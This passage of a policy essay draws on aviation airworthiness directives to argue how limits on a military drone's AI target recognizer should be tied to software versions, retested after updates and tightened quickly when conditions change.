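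Refusals also carry risks. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in a November memo, the Pentagon told senior officials to log any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". It is fair to ask officials to account for the consequences of refusing, but if they have to explain only their refusals, they will find it easier to approve. Recording both approvals and refusals would let a reviewer see whether cautious or permissive decisions had led to more deaths. It would also require staff who look for civilian casualties, and Gallego asked the defense secretary in June whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had anyone dedicated to that work.

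A signed record isn't enough by itself. In 1985, after finding damage to the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager responsible for the boosters waived it before each flight, including Challenger's last flight in January 1986, when a seal failed and seven astronauts died. NASA had a procedure, a record and a responsible official, but each safe landing made the next waiver easier to sign. An army could guard against this by letting a commander waive the same limit only twice a month. A third request would go to the approving authority, which could refuse it or order tests in the conditions for which commanders kept requesting waivers.

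## Revising limits when the system or the world changes

Repeated requests to waive the same limit are a sign that it needs revising. Some revisions can wait for the next edition of the flight manual, and regulators have a faster legal instrument for those that can't.

### Airworthiness directives

An airworthiness directive is a regulator's order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. It can require an inspection, a repair or a new limitation in the flight manual. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists, or will develop, in other aircraft of the same design. Each flight made without complying is a separate violation of the law. An operator can propose another way to remove the danger, but can't use it until the FAA approves it.

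A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and wait 30 days after issuing the final version before it takes effect. The FAA can skip these steps when a delay would endanger people. In an emergency it sends the directive straight to the aircraft's owners, who must comply with it as soon as they receive it. Adding a limit to the manual takes little work, since an operator can often insert a copy of the directive. The FAA usually estimates the cost at one hour's labor, or $85 per airplane.

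### When the surroundings change

On October 31, 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72 crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people aboard. It had been circling in freezing drizzle while it waited to land in Chicago. The certification rules covered clouds with a typical droplet size of up to about 0.05 mm, and drizzle drops can be several times larger. The drops ran back along the wing and froze behind the inflatable boots, where the boots couldn't crack the ice off. The ridge of ice disturbed the airflow until an aileron moved on its own and rolled the airplane over. The crash led the FAA to reconsider how pilots recognize icing.

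On December 9, the FAA prohibited ATR 42s and 72s from flying in known or forecast icing. Test crews then flew an ATR behind an Air Force tanker that sprayed water and saw the same ridge form. In January 1995 the FAA replaced the ban with narrower restrictions, and ATR fitted larger boots that year. Directives in 1996 gave crews of many similar turboprops a limit they could apply from the cockpit. If they saw signs of severe icing, such as ice in places where it didn't normally form, they had to ask air traffic control at once for a way out of the icing. The FAA didn't add large drops to its certification rules for new airliners until 2014.

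The 0.05 mm bound was a validity limit but never became an operating limitation, partly because pilots can't measure droplet size. A recognizer's makers would repeat this mistake if they stated the season when their footage was filmed only in a test report.

In the second case, the change came from mobile phone networks. Radio altimeters, which automatic landing systems rely on close to the ground, detect faint echoes at 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. In 2020 the US communications regulator opened nearby frequencies, from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz, to 5G and similar services. That October, the aviation standards body RTCA warned of a major risk of interference. The evidence for automatic landings no longer matched the conditions the airplanes flew in, even though the airplanes themselves had not changed.

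The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2021) took effect on December 9, 2021, and gave operators until January 4, the day before the FAA expected the new transmitters to start, to add a limit to their manuals. The limit prohibited automatic landing and several other low-visibility operations at any airport where an official notice to pilots reported interference. The list of airports could therefore change without a revision to the manual. The FAA noted that nobody had shown altimeters to be immune to the interference, so anyone who wanted to keep making these landings had to prove that their altimeters were.

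The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2023) replaced that order as transmitters spread. From July 2023, the prohibition covered the whole contiguous United States for airplanes without interference-resistant altimeters, and from February 2024 airlines couldn't operate such airplanes there at all. Canada had protected its airports by restricting nearby transmitters. In March 2026, its aviation authority told the FAA that those protections would shrink on July 1. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) extended the limits to Canadian airspace from that date. An airplane with a resistant altimeter is exempt from the operating limits.

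### When the aircraft turns out to be different

Sometimes engineers discover a fault in the aircraft even though its surroundings haven't changed. In June 2023, the FAA learned of flight tests and analysis showing that the 737 MAX's engine anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet if it ran in dry air for more than five minutes under certain conditions. Pieces of the inlet could then break off and hit a window, the wing or the tail. No inlet had failed in service. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023) took effect on August 25 and gave operators 15 days to add a limit to their manuals. According to The Independent, the limit barred crews from using the system in dry air for more than five minutes. The FAA also stopped airlines from dispatching the airplane with an anti-ice valve locked open.

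Crews turn on anti-ice whenever conditions meet the broad definition of icing, and running it unnecessarily had seemed to have almost no downside. On this airplane, though, forgetting to turn it off after leaving a cloud could be dangerous. A precaution may therefore need its own limit, and testers who add a precaution to a recognizer should check whether it needs one.

Repairing the system took much longer than imposing the limit. Boeing asked for an exemption so that regulators could certify the MAX 7 with the old system, but withdrew the request two months later, according to FlightGlobal. Its preferred redesign created another safety problem, The Air Current reports. The FAA has since certified the MAX 7 with a redesigned system.

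The fastest of the four cases began on October 30, 2025, when an A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The suspected component was L104, a version of the computer that moves the elevators and ailerons. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA's took effect on November 29 and required airlines to replace L104 with the older L103+ before an airplane's next flight, but it allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base.

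The software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation (2025), though some older airplanes needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of work on each of about 550 American airplanes. Airbus (2025) reported that by December 1, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected airplanes still needed the change.

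| Case | Warning | Limit in force | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATR 72 | Crash, October 31, 1994 | December 9, 1994 | Larger boots, 1995 |
| 5G | RTCA report, October 2020 | By January 4, 2022 | Resistant altimeters on US airliners by February 2024 |
| 737 MAX anti-ice | Test report, June 2023 | By September 9, 2023 | Redesigned system on the MAX 7, 2026 |
| A320 | Pitch-down, October 30, 2025 | November 29, 2025 | The older version, within days |

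In the first three cases, a written limit protected passengers while engineers worked on a repair. Airbus needed no such interval because airlines could reinstall a previous version. The system was somewhat worse than these dates suggest, though, because an ATR 42 had lost roll control in freezing rain in 1988, six years before Roselawn, and regulators had not restricted the type enough to prevent the later crash.

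### Major and minor changes

Manufacturers also change their designs for ordinary reasons, without a directive, and each change could invalidate a limit. Under American rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer has to show again that the affected parts of the design comply. Minor changes go through a simpler process. The FAA also lets designated engineers approve minor revisions to a flight manual, but reserves approval of some material for its own staff.

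Sorting changes this way works because engineers can usually trace what a part affects. New seat fabric has to pass a fire test, but nobody has to repeat the flutter tests. The sorting works less well when a manufacturer plays down its own change, as Boeing did with MCAS.

A neural network has no equivalent of seat fabric. Retraining can adjust all of its millions of numbers, even if the makers add only a few hundred pictures to the training set. New training can also damage what the network did well before, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The amount of new data is therefore a poor guide to whether a change is minor. It would be better to ask whether the change could alter any of the recognizer's labels:

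| Change to the invented recognizer | Limits based on false-target tests | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New screen layout | Stay | Whether operators read it correctly |
| Higher confidence threshold | Stay | Missed targets |
| Lower confidence threshold | Lapse | False targets in every permitted cell |
| New camera | Lapse | Everything, with new footage |
| Retraining | Lapse | Everything |
| Same network on a faster chip | Lapse unless its labels are identical | Stored pictures first, then everything if any label differs |

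A higher threshold is an unusually safe change, because it can remove labels but can't add any.

### Tying a limit to a version

If the limits lapse when the network changes, the sheet has to identify the exact version of the network. An approval for "the recognizer" would carry over to every later version without anyone deciding that it should. Version names also have to be hard to confuse. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order on the A320, identifies the computers by part number. The loadable version that airlines had to remove, 3945129118, differs only in its last digit from the one they could install, 3945129117.

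At startup, the munition could check its own software by calculating a checksum, a short code based on all the numbers in the network, and comparing it with the one on the approved sheet. Changing any of those numbers almost certainly changes the checksum, so a mislabeled file could no longer pass as version 4.2.

Keeping the old version and its limits valid also lets users decline an update. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that US airlines have avoided the newest flight management software for the 737 MAX for years because of glitches, preferring a version that Boeing introduced nearly a decade ago. In October 2026 the FAA reviewed one glitch, which can arise when a crew abandons a landing, and decided that it wasn't a safety risk because pilots keep full control and get clear indications. The airlines may have been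 too cautious about that glitch, but they were able to choose, and a brigade could make a similar choice if its approved version still had a current limitations sheet.

### A better average and a worse cell

Suppose the makers of the invented recognizer retrain version 4.2 on winter footage to make it usable in snow, and call the result 5.0. Testers run both versions on the same stored pictures from the 27 test cells over summer farmland:

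| Test cells | Trials | False targets, 4.2 | False targets, 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cells with contrast below 1 (prohibited) | 2,691 | 31 | 9 |
| Farm machinery, 1.5–2.0 km, contrast 1 to 3 | 299 | 0 | 12 |
| The other 17 permitted cells | 5,083 | 0 | 0 |
| All 27 cells | 8,073 | 31 (0.38%) | 21 (0.26%) |

The new version's overall false-target rate is about a third lower, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as more accurate. But the improvement is entirely in conditions where operators are not permitted to attack. In one cell where attacks are permitted, the rate has risen from zero to 4%.

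Chance is an unlikely explanation. The two versions disagree on 12 pictures in that cell, and 5.0 is wrong on all of them. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all 12 would go against 5.0 only once in 4,096 times. Checking 27 cells gives testers more chances to find such a result, which raises the odds to about 1 in 150.

The approving authority now has to go through the sheet line by line. Some of it never depended on the network. The 234 m margin on range came from camera angles, map errors and moving vehicles, so it can stay. The 50 m distance from trees was a judgment, and 5.0 provides no reason to relax it. Everything that came from tests of 4.2 lapses until fresh tests support it. If those tests confirmed the results from the stored pictures, the main changes would be:

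| Line | Version 4.2 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Range, contrast above 3 | 1.75 km | 1.75 km |
| Range, contrast 1 to 3 | 1.75 km | 1.25 km |
| Contrast below 1 | Do not attack | Do not attack |
| Snow | Prohibited | Prohibited until winter tests |

The bad cell concerns only farm machinery, but the shorter range has to apply to every vehicle, because an operator who already knew that the object was a tractor wouldn't need the limit. The shorter range is 1.25 km because the bad cell begins at 1.5 km and the margin is 0.25 km.

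The contrast limit also stays, although version 5.0 did much better at contrasts below 1. If its nine false targets were spread evenly, each of the nine cells would have one in 299 trials, and the testers' rule allowed none. Testing the same 27 combinations over snowy fields would take another 8,073 trials. Until those are done, the army would not have the winter weapon it asked for, and the weapon it has would have a shorter range in summer.

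It might reasonably reject 5.0 and ask the makers to film more tractors. The next version would need tests in all the permitted cells, not just the one that failed, because correcting the errors on tractors could cause errors elsewhere. Operators would also need some retraining. After months with 4.2 they know roughly when to distrust it, and those habits could mislead them with a version that makes different mistakes.

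### Testing faster than flying

A recognizer is much faster to retest after a change than an airplane because testers can reuse stored pictures. A new wing requires new flights, but testers can run a new network on all 8,073 pictures in less than five minutes at 30 pictures a second.

Test pictures become less useful once the makers learn the results. If the testers tell the makers that version 5.0 failed on farm machinery, the makers will keep retraining until the model gets those 299 pictures right, and the pictures will in effect have become training data. A failure on used pictures is still good evidence against a version, but a pass is good evidence only if the pictures haven't influenced the makers.

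Collecting these for the 18 permitted cells takes 5,382 trials, or about 269 flights at 20 useful encounters each, which is 27 days at ten flights a day. The flights can take place before a new version arrives, because the camera records the same scene whichever network later examines it. The approving authority could keep collecting footage and lock it away, then test each new version on the day it arrives. At ten flights a day, it could judge roughly one version a month.

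### Updates in the middle of a war

A month of testing can be too long. In Ukraine, both sides change their drones' software and radio frequencies within weeks as the other adapts. If enemy crews hang a new kind of netting on their tanks and the recognizer stops detecting them, more soldiers die with every week of testing.

Pentagon policy requires retesting after software changes but also calls for fast updates. Directive 3000.09, as last published in 2023, requires software changes after operational testing to undergo regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. These tests must identify any new operating states, such as searching or attacking. A retrained recognizer can have the same operating states as before and still mistake tractors for tanks, so listing the states isn't enough to catch such errors. In January 2026, a strategy memo from Defense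 Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the newest commercial AI models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. The memo concerns general-purpose models more than target recognizers, but it shows how fast the leadership wants updates.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends continuous testing, including after a system enters service, and certification task by task. Both would suit a recognizer that changes every month. But the guidebook doesn't assign responsibilities, so a program could follow its testing advice and still have nobody responsible for withdrawing an old limitations sheet and signing a new one. The authority that signed the first sheet should do this and also decide whether an update is minor.

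Approving a range of changes in advance would save time. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical software that uses machine learning. The maker submits a plan describing the updates, how it will test each one and why the risks remain acceptable. It can then release updates that fit the plan without a new application. An army could let the makers retrain the recognizer on new footage of tracked vehicles, with the same camera and type of network, and release the result if it passed the locked-away test in every permitted cell. Adding trucks with mounted guns, or permitting attacks in villages, would fall outside the plan. People might later use a plan written in peacetime as an excuse to skip judgment, so the authority should still see every result, including failures.

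Approvals could also expire, as airliners' navigation databases do every 28 days because runways and radio beacons change. A recognizer's sheet might last 90 days. Before renewing it, the authority would check whether the civilian vehicles and countryside in recent pictures still resembled those in the tests. An expiry date in the middle of an offensive would be dangerous, however, and soldiers would probably ignore it. Allowing one short extension, signed by a named officer, seems a sensible compromise.

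When an update goes wrong, the quickest remedy is to return to the previous version, as airlines did with the A320. To do this, the army has to keep the old version, its sheet and some operators who remember it, and a unit has to be able to reload it in the field without new parts. The old weaknesses also return. If the army adopted 5.1 because 4.2 couldn't detect tanks under netting, units that go back to 4.2 will miss those tanks again. That may be acceptable for a few weeks, especially if the fault in 5.1 endangers civilians.

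Reverting to an earlier version doesn't help when the world has changed. Suppose farmers near the front start welding steel cages onto their tractors for protection from drones. In one week, operators log 40 caged tractors, and the recognizer labels three of them as armored vehicles. At a false-target rate of 1%, three or more errors in 40 would happen less than once in 100 times. The authority can act without knowing why the recognizer is failing. It could send every unit an order, effective on receipt, that prohibits attacks based on the recognizer's labels in listed districts, and update the list as reports of cages come in.

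Limits should change this quickly only when they are being tightened. A district should stay on the list until the model has been tested on caged tractors. If enemy tanks are in those districts too, the prohibition will keep the model from being used against them, so the makers should start filming caged tractors the same day.
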